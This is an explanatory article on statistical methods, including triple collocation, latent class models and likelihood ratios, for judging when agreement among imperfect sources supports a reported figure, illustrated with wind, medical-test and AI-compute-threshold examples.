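| One-factor analysis | Mental tests | May differ | Correlations with the latent variable |

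In practice, the three-source Grubbs formula and triple collocation differ mainly in how they treat scale. The Grubbs formula counts the difference in scale between x and the other two sources as random error, so in the example it gives x an error variance of 1,704 instead of 1,600. Triple collocation is better for proxies such as electricity use, whose scale is rarely certain.

### Regression on a noisy source

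The real scale of y relative to x is two-thirds, but fitting a line to the delivery estimates plotted against the electricity estimates would give a slope of only Cxy/Cxx = 600/2,500 = 0.24. This slope is the real scale multiplied by 0.36, the reliability of x.

The slope shrinks because many of the sites with the highest electricity estimates happen to have positive errors. The delivery estimates don't share those errors, so they rise less than x does. Statisticians call this effect attenuation, and they call models that allow for it errors-in-variables models. Stoffelen's thesis, *Scatterometry* (1998), which reprints the triple collocation paper, gives an example with winds. If true winds have a standard deviation of 5 metres per second and one instrument's error has a standard deviation of 2, a second, unbiased instrument will show an average slope of 25/29, or 0.86, against the first.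 (Stoffelen prints 0.84, but his formula gives 0.86.) Someone who trusted the first instrument would conclude that the second reads 14% too low.

The same mistake could make an honest company look dishonest. Even if the company reported every site's resource use exactly, regressing its reports on x would give a slope of 0.36, and the company would appear to overstate use at its small sites and understate it at its large ones.

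A third source corrects the slope. Dividing the covariance of y and z by the covariance of x and z gives

scale of y relative to x = Cyz/Cxz = 392/588 = 0.67

Economists call z an instrumental variable here because it moves with the true value but is unrelated to the error in x, so that error affects neither covariance. Vogelzang and Stoffelen derive the same formula for calibrating y in triple collocation. The offset of y relative to x is then the mean of y minus the scale times the mean of x.

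The correction fails if the instrument shares an error with the source it is meant to correct. If the errors of x and y were correlated enough to raise Cxy from 600 to 850, using y as the instrument would put the scale of z at 392/850 = 0.46 instead of 0.65.

### Results for ocean winds and aerosols

In the original study, Stoffelen compared three sources of wind data from March 1995: anemometers on US weather buoys, a radar on the European satellite ERS-1 that infers the wind from the roughness of the sea, and a US forecast model. He analysed each wind as two components, one along the satellite's track and one across it. The estimated standard deviations of the errors, in metres per second, were:

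| Source | Along-track error | Across-track error |
|---|---|---|
| Buoys | 2.02 | 1.89 |
| Satellite radar | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| Forecast model | 1.11 | 1.15 |

The true winds had standard deviations of 4.68 and 5.24, so even the buoys had a reliability of at least about 0.84. Compared with the buoys, the radar read about 4% low and the forecast model about 6% high.

The buoys had the largest estimated errors, even though they are the only source that measures the wind directly and researchers often treat them as the truth. Their errors were large because Stoffelen defined the true wind as the wind at the coarse resolution of the forecast model. A buoy measures the wind at one point, so local variation counts as error. When he removed an estimate of that variation, the buoys' errors fell to 1.41 and 1.21. He also had to allow for the small-scale detail that the buoys and the radar both detect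 and the model misses, which would otherwise count as a correlated error. He took this allowance from an earlier study because he could not estimate it from the three sources alone.

The ranking of sources for the company's sites could similarly depend on how the true value is defined. If the true value is a site's use over a whole year, a precise count on one day could have a larger error than a rough annual estimate.

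*Summarizing multiple aspects of triple collocation analysis in a single diagram* comes closer to an outside test. It compares three measurements of aerosols (fine particles in the air) over the Atlantic, using 2,344 matched sets of readings. An airborne laser instrument had an estimated correlation with the truth of 0.93 and an estimated error of 0.027, while a polarimeter on the same aircraft had a correlation of 0.80 and an error of 0.064. Earlier campaigns that compared both types of instrument with Sun photometers found typical differences of 0.01 for the laser and 0.04 for the polarimeter. Triple collocation therefore ranked the two correctly, although its error estimates were higher than those differences. The earlier campaigns took place under other conditions, so the two sets of figures need not match.

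### When two of the three sources share an error

Now suppose the electricity and delivery analysts both take their conversion factors from the same trade report, which has a different factor for each type of site, some too high and others too low. Each source is exactly as accurate as before, but the errors of x and y now have a correlation of about 0.42. This raises the correlation between x and y from 0.48 to 0.68, while the other two correlations stay the same.

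| Source | Actual correlation with the truth | Triple collocation estimate |
|---|---|---|
| x (electricity) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| y (deliveries) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| z (images) | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The formula treats everything that x and y have in common as the true value, including their shared errors. Because z does not share those errors, it appears to be the least accurate of the three, even though it is the only source whose errors are independent.

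An outsider who used these results to combine the sources would make matters worse. With the sources on a common scale, inverse-variance weighting would give z about 5% of the weight, compared with 29% if the errors had been independent. But z should get more weight when the other two share an error, and the best weights would give it about 35%.

Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, found the same pattern with the three-cornered hat. They treated 1,460 humidity profiles as the truth and added errors of known size to make three data sets. When the errors in two of the data sets had a correlation of about 0.2, the estimated standard deviations of those errors were 9% and 12% too low, and the estimate for the third data set was 8% too high. When the correlation was nearly 0.5, the first two estimates were 18% and 37% too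 low, and the third was about 15% too high.

A shared error can also hide a difference in quality between sources. *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization* (Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation of one source with an error variance of 1 and two with error variances of 3. The errors of the two less accurate sources had a correlation of 0.33. The expected estimate of the error variance was 2 for all three sources.

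The extreme case is a source that copies another. Anthes and Rieckh (2018), in *Estimating observation and model error variances using multiple data sets*, applied the three-cornered hat to atmospheric data from four stations in the western Pacific. The temperatures in their satellite data set came directly from a forecast model that was also in the comparison. Whenever the calculation included both the satellite data and that model, the estimated temperature error of the satellite data was exactly zero.

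*The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products* (Balasubramaniam and Ruf, 2025) tests which assumptions matter most. It simulates 100,000 wind measurements from each of three sources, breaks one assumption at a time, and runs each test 1,000 times. The distribution of the true winds made little difference, and neither did an offset or extra noise in the reference source. When the reference had the wrong scale, all the error estimates were wrong by about the same proportion, up to roughly 20%, as one would expect because the reference sets the unit for the others.

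Correlated errors distorted the estimates most. When the two sources other than the reference shared an error, the estimates broke down at an error correlation of about 0.3 in one test and about 0.5 in another. A correlation between the reference and one other source changed the estimates by less than 5%. But the formulas treat all three sources alike except for the choice of unit, so this smaller effect probably reflects how much noise each simulated source had. The 0.3 and 0.5 thresholds may therefore not apply generally, and errors shared with the reference may not always be harmless.

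It is also easy to misjudge whether real sources share errors. Balasubramaniam and Ruf subtracted the winds in the weather reconstruction ERA5 from those of two satellites and found the differences strongly correlated. Both differences include ERA5's error, so they would correlate even if the satellites' own errors were independent, and the correlation alone doesn't show that the satellites share errors. The covariance of the differences is Grubbs's estimate of ERA5's error variance.

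### What a fourth source adds

Four sources give six correlations, but the one-factor model has only four unknown loadings, so the two extra correlations can reveal a shared error. Suppose a fourth source, w, has independent errors and a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. It will correlate at 0.30 with x, 0.40 with y and 0.35 with z.

Triple collocation can now use sets of three sources that do not include both x and y. The set y, z and w gives the correct correlations with the truth, which are 0.8 for y, 0.7 for z and 0.5 for w. The set x, z and w gives 0.6 for x. If the errors in x and y were independent, the two sources would correlate at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. They actually correlate at 0.68, and the extra 0.20 comes from their shared error.

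This calculation relies on knowing that x and y are the pair with the shared error. The same six correlations fit equally well if x and y have independent errors and correlate with the truth at 0.71 and 0.95, while z and w have errors that correlate at 0.14. More data from these four sources can't show which explanation is right. Outsiders can only tell by finding out how the analysts made their estimates, for example that two of them used the same trade report.

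Published methods need similar information. *Triple Collocation Analysis for Two Error-Correlated Datasets* (González-Gambau, Turiel and colleagues, 2020) reviews several. An early four-source method assumed all the errors were uncorrelated. A later one estimates the error covariance of one pair, but the analyst has to say which pair. A more recent version finds the pair automatically, but the analyst must name one source that is independent of the others.

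González-Gambau and colleagues' method works with three sources even when two of them have correlated errors, but it requires all three to have the same scale. The covariance of the independent source with either of the others is then the variance of the true value, and any extra covariance within the correlated pair is shared error. They used the method to compare two ways of processing data from the same satellite, with a second satellite as the independent source. The newer processing reduced the error at 80% of the points on a world map. Equal scales are plausible for two satellites that measure the same radiation, but much less plausible for electricity bills and delivery records.

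Anthes and Rieckh had four sources, so they could estimate each source's error three times, each time comparing it with a different pair of the others. They found that the estimates were generally close and concluded that the error correlations were probably small. This agreement is reasonable evidence against a strong correlation between the errors of just two sources, since that would affect some of the estimates and not others. It is weaker evidence against an error common to all four sources, which would lower all three estimates by the same amount.

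Adding more sources does not solve this problem. Zwieback and colleagues showed that when all the scales are equal, comparing M sources determines only M(M − 1)/2 of the M(M + 1)/2 unknowns in their error variances and covariances. For four sources, that is six of ten. Their simplest example has five sensors that always agree. The sensors could be perfect or could all be making the same error every time.

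### Limits on what the comparison can establish

Triple collocation can't detect a constant bias common to all the sources, even with unlimited data, because offsets leave the covariances unchanged. It can't identify absolute scale either, since the sources' scales would still match if every source understated the true value by 20%. An outsider needs at least one source with a trustworthy scale and offset to use the results to judge the level of the company's resource use.

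The quantity the sources have in common may be the wrong one. Vogelzang and Stoffelen describe the "truth" in their equations as the common part of the signal. Electricity bills, delivery records and satellite images might all reflect the size of a site more closely than its use of the resource. The three would then agree well and appear reliable, even though they mainly measured size.

The estimated error variance is sometimes negative, which is impossible for a real variance. Anthes and Rieckh got negative values for part of one weather model's profile at Guam, where the model's error was close to zero. They list small samples, correlated errors and large differences in quality between the sources as possible causes. O'Bryon's program printed negative variances but set the corresponding standard deviations to zero. González-Gambau and colleagues interpret a negative value as meaning that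 the error is too small to estimate given the sampling noise.

Their interpretation makes sense for a small sample, but a negative estimate from a large sample is a warning that two sources share an error. In the example with x, y and z, y's estimated error variance becomes negative once the correlation between x and y exceeds 0.75, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. When the correlation between x and y is 0.68, the estimates all look plausible but are already badly wrong.

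The number of cases also matters. If the sources have equal scales and similar error variances, and the errors follow bell curves and are independent from case to case, Zwieback and colleagues give the relative standard error of an estimated error variance as approximately

√(5/N)

where N is the number of cases. With 100 cases the standard error is 22% of the error variance, and with 500 it is 10%. Twenty quarterly reports would leave it at 50%. Estimating the scales as well adds further uncertainty, particularly if one of the covariances is close to zero, because the formulas divide by it.

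Repeated measurements of nearly the same thing add less information than their number suggests. Stoffelen had 40,091 matched sets of winds, but they came from only 1,465 independent buoy measurements. Vogelzang and Stoffelen say collecting enough data typically takes a year.

Outsiders cannot calculate covariances from a single reported figure and three estimates of it, so they have to estimate the errors from other cases and assume that the errors are similar in this one.

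## Sources that answer yes or no

Triple collocation and related methods compare sources that give amounts, but many facts that outsiders want to check are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has an infection or whether an AI developer trained a model with more computation than the threshold above which it must report the model to a regulator. Medical researchers often have to answer such questions without a definitive test. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, for example, compares three imperfect tests for a parasitic disease among women in Cameroon: microscopy of urine, a genetic test on swabs, and an examination of the cervix under magnification.

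### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Prevalence is the share of the group that is infected. A latent class model treats each person's true status, infected or uninfected, as unobserved and estimates the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity from the pattern of test results. The simplest version assumes that the tests' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent among infected people and also among uninfected people.

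For the reporting threshold, AI models take the place of patients. Suppose outsiders have a list of 1,000 models and three sources that each judge whether a model exceeded the threshold. Source A works from the electricity use of the developer's data centre and source B from the number of chips there. Source C answers yes only when press reports describe a training run that large. In this hypothetical world, 20% of the models exceeded the threshold. A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, B has 80% and 75%, and C has 50% and 95%. If the errors are independent, the share of models for which A and B answer yes and C answers no is

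0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.091

The first product covers the models that exceeded the threshold and the second covers the false alarms. Outsiders see only the total, 91 models, and have to work backwards from eight such totals.

### Counting unknowns against data

Two yes-or-no tests sort people into four groups. The four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary independently, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and two accuracy rates for each test. A third test gives eight groups and seven independent shares, which matches the seven unknowns.

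| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if both are used in two populations with different prevalences. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, the second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence.

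Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Among 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, 14 tested positive on both, 13 on only one and 528 on neither. Among 1,322 people at a Missouri sanatorium, the corresponding numbers were 887, 68 and 367. The solution puts prevalence at 2.7% in the first group and 72% in the second, and the share of infections missed at 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

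That is good agreement, although the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study and could not reveal false positives. Hui and Walter also suggest that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests are hardly unrelated. An outsider who split AI models into those from large and small developers would face a different problem. The prevalences would probably differ, but so would the press coverage, and therefore the sensitivity of source C.

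Having as many frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* credits the statistician Leo Goodman with establishing this in 1974. For instance, if Hui and Walter's two populations had the same prevalence, the second would repeat the information in the first. As in triple collocation, every solution has a mirror image, here with the infected and uninfected groups swapped. Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that the standard test does better than chance.

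### Guessing the truth and scoring the sources

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a procedure for finding the solution. Dawid and Skene developed it for errors in patient records, and it also handles questions with more than two possible answers. Applied to the 1,000 models, it works as follows.

1. Guess the truth. A majority vote of the three sources puts 202 models above the threshold.
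2. Score the sources against that guess. A gets a sensitivity of 92%, B gets 90% and C gets 55%. Their specificities are 91%, 78% and 96%.
3. Reweight the cases. Bayes' rule combines the guessed prevalence with the scores to give each model a probability of having exceeded the threshold. When A answers no and B and C answer yes, the odds are 202/798 × 0.084/0.906 × 0.896/0.224 × 0.550/0.036, or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 59%.
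4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the vote, so that a model with a probability of 59% counts as 0.59 of a yes and 0.41 of a no. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

| A | B | C | Models | Probability after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 73 | 99% | 99% |
| yes | yes | no | 91 | 82% | 79% |
| yes | no | yes | 21 | 83% | 86% |
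| yes | no | no | 75 | 13% | 24% |
| no | yes | yes | 17 | 59% | 47% |
| no | yes | no | 179 | 4% | 4% |
| no | no | yes | 29 | 5% | 7% |
| no | no | no | 515 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The first scores are too high because step 2 scores each source against a majority vote that includes the source's own answer. Repeating the steps removes this advantage, and B's estimated sensitivity falls from 90% to its correct value of 80%. The final probabilities also overturn the majority vote for the 17 models where B and C outvoted A. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is sure only to find the best-fitting rates. Those are the right rates here because the example's errors really are independent.

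### How the answer depends on independence

Repeating the steps until the numbers settle makes it hard to see what the estimates rest on. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, therefore derived formulas for three tests. In terms of covariances, and with π for the prevalence, they amount to

sensitivity of A = share of yes answers from A + √(Cab × Cac / Cbc) × √((1 − π)/π)

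Triple collocation uses the same fraction that appears under the first root. In the example, A answers yes for 26% of the models, the first root is 0.32 and the second is 2, so A's estimated sensitivity is 0.26 + 0.32 × 2 = 0.90. A source with no information about the truth would have a sensitivity equal to its share of yes answers. Any estimate above that share comes from the source's agreement with the other sources, so shared errors inflate the estimate here too.

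The prevalence comes from comparing the three-way association among the tests with the pairwise associations. Pepe and Janes write that they have no intuitive explanation for this. One explanation is that a yes-or-no quantity is skewed unless yes and no are equally common, and three tests that follow it inherit the skew. Pairwise covariances cannot show the direction of that skew.

Pepe and Janes tried the method on three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true condition they knew. The errors were strongly dependent. The model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%. Their formulas and published frequencies give the following accuracy rates, with the model's figures approximate:

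| Hearing test | Estimated sensitivity | True sensitivity | Estimated false-positive rate | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| 2 | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

Someone who relied on the model would have classed people as impaired when at least two tests were positive, which would have misclassified 42% of those with normal hearing. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the published version of the paper, concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

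The assumption that tests err independently often fails, because severe disease is easier for every test to detect. The problem is especially serious for the reporting threshold, which divides a continuous amount of computation into two categories. All three sources are likely to recognise a model that used ten times the threshold, but all three may miss one that exceeded it by 5%. Their errors would then be dependent even if the analysts shared no data or methods.

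### Why a good fit does not settle the matter

Three sources again leave no spare data for testing the independence model. Other explanations also fit the table of 1,000 models exactly. Suppose sources A and B both answer yes when a data centre is large but its chips spend much of their time on other work. Then, of the 91 models for which only A and B answer yes, perhaps 30 exceeded the threshold instead of 72. The eight totals stay the same, but the prevalence falls from 20% to 16% and source C's sensitivity rises from 50% to 63%.

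A fourth source leaves six frequencies to spare, and each further source leaves more. But Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that with a small number of tests, models with different kinds of dependence can fit about equally well and still give different sensitivities, specificities and prevalences. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work in *Latent Class Analysis* and wrote that telling the forms of dependence apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer. Few reported claims will ever have ten separate outside sources.

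Statisticians can allow for dependence between tests by using a random-effects model, which gives each case an unobserved score that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on several tests at once. The score might represent the severity of a disease or an AI model's distance from the threshold.

Keddie, Baerenbold, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulated data to compare results with and without this correction. Each data set had 500 people, an expected prevalence of 50%, and five tests (a culture test and four blood tests). All five tests had a median sensitivity of 65%. Median specificity was 99% for the culture test and 90% for the blood tests. The blood tests' errors were independent in one scenario. In the other three, they were dependent among infected people, uninfected people or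 both. The researchers generated 1,000 data sets per scenario and fitted five models to each one.

When the blood tests' errors were dependent among infected people but the model assumed independence, the 95% intervals for those tests' sensitivity contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The results were worst for the culture test's specificity, even though that test's errors were independent. The model underestimated it, and the intervals contained the true value less than 15% of the time. Treating the culture test as perfect was worse still. The intervals for its sensitivity and specificity never contained the true values, and the model underestimated the blood tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points.

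Allowing for dependence between tests among infected people when there was none reduced efficiency by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend including it even when researchers are unsure whether it exists. That seems sound for five tests, but their simulated errors had the same mathematical form as the correction, and real errors may have a different one. The most general model, which allowed for dependence among both infected and uninfected people, also had trouble converging, and they discarded 3% to 13% of its runs.

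They then reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial disease, in 320 patients in Thailand. The independence model fitted worst, so five tests can be enough to reject it. Choosing a replacement was harder, because a model with dependence only among infected patients predicted the data almost as well as one with dependence in both groups. The two models' estimates of the blood tests' specificity differed by 2 to 9 percentage points.

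Prior information can also make up for missing data. Two tests in one population provide only three frequencies for estimating five unknowns, so reliable outside values for two of the accuracy rates would leave enough data to estimate the rest. In the melioidosis study, for instance, the researchers assumed that the culture test never gave a false positive. Koukounari and colleagues recommend informative priors, meaning probability distributions based on earlier knowledge, when there are only three or four tests and no definitive check is feasible. But when the data cannot determine a rate, the estimate depends on the prior, and collecting more cases will not correct a bad prior.

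### Checking a random subset definitively

Someone with access to the developers' training records could decide between the two explanations of the 1,000 models by checking a random 20 of the 91 models for which only A and B answer yes. If the errors are independent, 79% of the 91 exceeded the threshold, so the records should confirm about 16 of the 20. If A and B share a mistake, 33% did, so the records should confirm about 7. A cut-off at 12 would pick the wrong explanation only about 1% of the time.

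Another source of the same kind would not help in this way. An analyst who counted the cooling equipment at each data centre would also answer yes when the chips were busy with other work, and this extra yes would make the mistake look better supported. A definitive check reveals which answers are wrong, so it can show directly whether A and B are wrong in the same cases.

Albert and Dodd (2008) developed this compromise in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, which combines verified and unverified cases in one model. They found that partial verification makes it easier to choose between competing models. According to a summary by the NIH, the US medical research agency, verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between raters.

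The minimum percentage depends on the number of cases and how rare the condition is. Koukounari and colleagues simulated five tests for schistosomiasis in 36 scenarios, with definitive results for none, 20% or 50% of the people. The hardest scenario had 250 people, a prevalence of 8%, random-effects dependence and no definitive results. Errors in the average estimated sensitivity ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. The three models they fitted agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the errors, although all three fitted poorly. With definitive results for 20% of the people, errors of up to 10 points remained in small samples. Having some definitive results generally mattered much more than fitting the right model.

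They recommend checking at least 50 of 250 people, chosen at random, and ideally 125. At a prevalence of 8%, however, 50 random people would include only about four infected people, which is very few for judging sensitivity. They consider definitive checks less important with 1,000 people and a high prevalence.

Egami and Shin (2026) compared the two approaches on real data in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. Their method builds on Dawid and Skene's model but lets error rates depend on observed features of each case, such as how difficult a text is. This matters for language models, whose mistakes tend to coincide because the models share training data, architectures and prompts (*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, 2026).

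Three language models labelled whether each of 1,412 online complaints in China accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. Egami and Shin then estimated how strongly such an accusation predicted whether officials passed the complaint upwards. The benchmark was a coefficient of −1.04, estimated from expert labels for every complaint.

| Labels used | Estimate | How often 95% intervals contained the benchmark |
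|---|---|---|
| One language model at a time | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three language models, no expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| Language models plus 500 random expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The method without expert labels came slightly closer to the benchmark on the full data, but its intervals were too narrow. Using 500 expert labels gave a reliable margin of error, but those labels covered 35% of the complaints, a larger share than most outsiders could audit.

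Auditors with a smaller budget could check a larger share of the models on which the sources disagree, provided they know each model's chance of selection and adjust for it. Albert and Dodd's 2008 analysis includes designs in which that chance depends on the test results. If a developer decides which training records to open, the auditors learn about those models but cannot safely apply the error rates they find to the rest.

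## When agreement among sources supports a claim

Outsiders can seldom open a company's records, even for a random sample. More often they have one reported figure and a few sources that roughly match it, and they must decide whether the match is a reason to believe the figure. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The sources agree with the reported figure.
2. Once the true value is fixed, one source's error gives no information about another's.
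3. If the reported figure were false, the sources would probably have disagreed with it.
4. The reported figure is therefore probably true.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion depends on how plausible the figure was beforehand. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if a stated alternative is. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises a probability of 50% to 82%, but a probability of 10% to only 33%.

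Agreement among sources can mislead when someone has selected which sources to cite. Suppose a company reports 100 units, the true value is 70, and ten independent estimates each have an error with a standard deviation of 30. There is a 21% chance that at least three of the ten will fall within 10 units of 100. An article that cites only those estimates will seem to confirm a false figure.

### Could the sources have disagreed?

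A source that would have matched the report whatever the truth was provides no support for it. For a source with bell-shaped errors, no systematic error and a standard deviation of σ, a reading of 100 favours a true value of 100 over one of 70 by a likelihood ratio of

exp(30² / 2σ²)

For several equally good independent sources that average 100, the ratios multiply.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the report is true, starting from 50% |
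|---|---|---|
| One source, standard deviation 30 | 1.65 | 62% |
| Three such sources, error correlation 0.5 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Three such sources, independent errors | 4.5 | 82% |
| One source, standard deviation 10 | 90 | 99% |

It would take nine independent sources with a standard deviation of 30 to match the one with a standard deviation of 10.

People often call a source "consistent with" a report when the report lies within the source's margin of error. False reports meet this standard more easily when the source is imprecise. If the margin is one standard deviation, the noisy source will be consistent with a report of 100 in 68% of cases when the true value is 100 and in 48% when it is 70, so consistency is only 1.4 times as likely when the report is true. For the precise source, the percentages are 68% and 2.3%, a ratio of 30.

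The ratio also depends on which alternative the figure is compared with. The precise source's reading of 100 is strong evidence against a true value of 70, but it favours 100 over 90 by a ratio of only 1.65. Anyone who says a source supports a figure should therefore say which alternatives the source counts against.

### Three detectors and a copy

The error from counting a hidden copy as a separate source is easiest to see with yes-or-no sources. Suppose that 20% of claims are true, and that three detectors each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Each yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. If the detectors are independent, the prior odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1 after one yes, 16 to 1 after two and 128 to 1 after three, which is a probability of 99.2%.

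If one of the three detectors merely repeats another's answer, the probability that the claim is true is 94.1%. The chance that it is false rises from 0.8% to 5.9%, even though the three answers look the same. If all three answers come from a single detector, the probability that the claim is true is 66.7%.

### How sources come to share errors

The simplest way for sources to lack independence is for one to copy another, and an outsider can sometimes recognise this from identical digits or a repeated mistake. It is harder to notice when several documents that did not copy each other all derive from the same earlier one.

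Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced a popular figure for the energy use of ChatGPT. Of 100 news articles they found by searching for the subject, 53 gave a figure of 3 watt-hours per query or said that a query used ten times as much energy as a Google search. The comparison came from a 2023 interview in which the chairman of Google's parent company said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. Someone then multiplied 0.3 watt-hours per search, a figure from a 2009 Google blog post, by ten. The 53 articles are therefore not 53 independent sources for the figure, and hardly even one, because the chairman had no connection with ChatGPT's developer and neither number was a measurement of ChatGPT.

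If the articles trace back to a document from the company under scrutiny, comparing them with the company's report only checks consistency. The comparison can expose a contradiction, but a match shows only that the company's figures agree with each other.

Analysts can also share a method without sharing data, as when they apply the same conversion factor to their own readings. Even different methods can all give wrong results if they depend on the same mistaken assumption.

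A shared definition can be harder to spot because every source may be accurate by its own standard. Suppose a company says it "used" 100 units. Three outsiders count deliveries, serial numbers and installed equipment, and all get 100, but 30 of the units never left standby. The sources agree on how many units the company owns, and readers take this as confirmation of how many it used.

### Adjusting an estimate towards the published figure

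Analysts who know the reported figure may produce estimates closer to it, even without intending to deceive. If the reported figure is 100, an analyst who gets 70 will probably look for a mistake, but one who gets 98 may not.

Measurements of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own, may show this effect. Before 2001, published values of its distance modulus (a logarithmic measure of distance) ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8, far more widely than their stated errors allowed. In 2001, a well-publicised Hubble Space Telescope project adopted a value of 18.50 ± 0.10. Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, collected 31 measurements from after 2002. If 18.50 was right and the stated errors were accurate, about 38% of the measurements should have fallen within half a standard deviation of it, but 68% did. In a statistical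 test, the probability of so large a departure from the expected pattern was 0.0023.

Schaefer considered three explanations. The first was that the papers shared data or methods, but he found substantial overlap in only two of the 31. The second was that astronomers had overstated their uncertainties, but before 2001 the same methods had produced errors much larger than the stated uncertainties. He favoured the third, a bandwagon effect, in which researchers choose among reasonable inputs until the result looks right, hold back discordant results, or face tougher referees when they submit discordant results. Measurements of the Small Magellanic Cloud, which the Hubble project had not covered, showed no similar clustering. This comparison is useful, though only five of those measurements dated from after 2002.

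*Clustering of Local Group distances* (2014) reexamined whether publication bias or correlated measurements were responsible. Either would make the 31 papers worth far fewer than 31 independent measurements. An average of 14 recent measurements had a stated precision of ±0.02, but Schaefer advised astronomers to return to about ±0.10. The value of 18.50 may still have been right, but the later papers added much less support for it than they seemed to.

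The chi-squared test can show that sources agree too closely for their stated errors, as well as that they disagree too much. Three estimates of 99, 100 and 101, each with a standard deviation of 30, would fall this close together by chance about once in 900 times. Estimates of 75, 100 and 125 are scattered about as much as expected. They have the same average as the first three, so they favour 100 over 70 by the same likelihood ratio of 4.5.

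Even a small chance of adjustment can greatly weaken the evidence from a precise source. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analyst whose estimate has a standard deviation of 10 adjusted it to centre on 100 whatever the true value. The likelihood ratio favouring a true value of 100 over 70, given a reading of 100, then falls from 90 to about 17. Schaefer recommends that researchers specify all their choices in advance or publish the result of every reasonable combination of choices.

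### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied the argument from agreement mainly through the example of witnesses. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so several false witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one. He compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles.

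On this reasoning, agreement about something specific should count for more. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, distinguishes two measures of how well statements A and B fit together:

degree of agreement = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

striking agreement = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If two witnesses both name Steve as the robber, and two others both say it was Steve, Martin or David, the first measure is 1 for each pair. The second measure, which the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed, is higher for the pair who name Steve. If two sources place a company's use in the same range, the second measure is 2 when that range had a prior probability of 50% and 100 when it had a prior probability of 1%.

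Striking agreement among sources needs an explanation, but accuracy is only one possibility. Lewis's reasoning applies only when false witnesses would be likely to give different answers, and a published figure gives them the same answer to repeat. Suppose two independent sources each find the true value half the time and otherwise pick one of 100 equally likely numbers. If both give the published figure, the likelihood ratio in its favour is about 10,000. If each source instead repeats the published figure whenever it fails to find the true value, the ratio is only 4.

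Lewis also held that agreement could not establish anything unless each witness had some credibility alone. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would make their story credible even if none of them was credible alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Michael Huemer and then Olsson proved him wrong, given the standard definition of independence. The likelihood ratios of independent witnesses multiply. A witness whose word has no bearing on the claim has a ratio of 1, so the product is still 1 however many such witnesses agree.

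Huemer later rejected the definitions behind this proof, and Ted Poston has argued that the result depends on treating coherence in terms of probability. The standard definitions seem right for checking a reported figure, because outsiders want to know how much a source should change the probability that the figure is true. Even a source that correlates only weakly with the truth can add support, but sources whose reports are unrelated to the truth add none, however many of them agree.

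Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, later proved that no measure of coherence based only on the statements' content can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of statements is more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent and equally credible. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses pairs of sets in which one set is more probable when the sources' reliability is low and the other when it is high.

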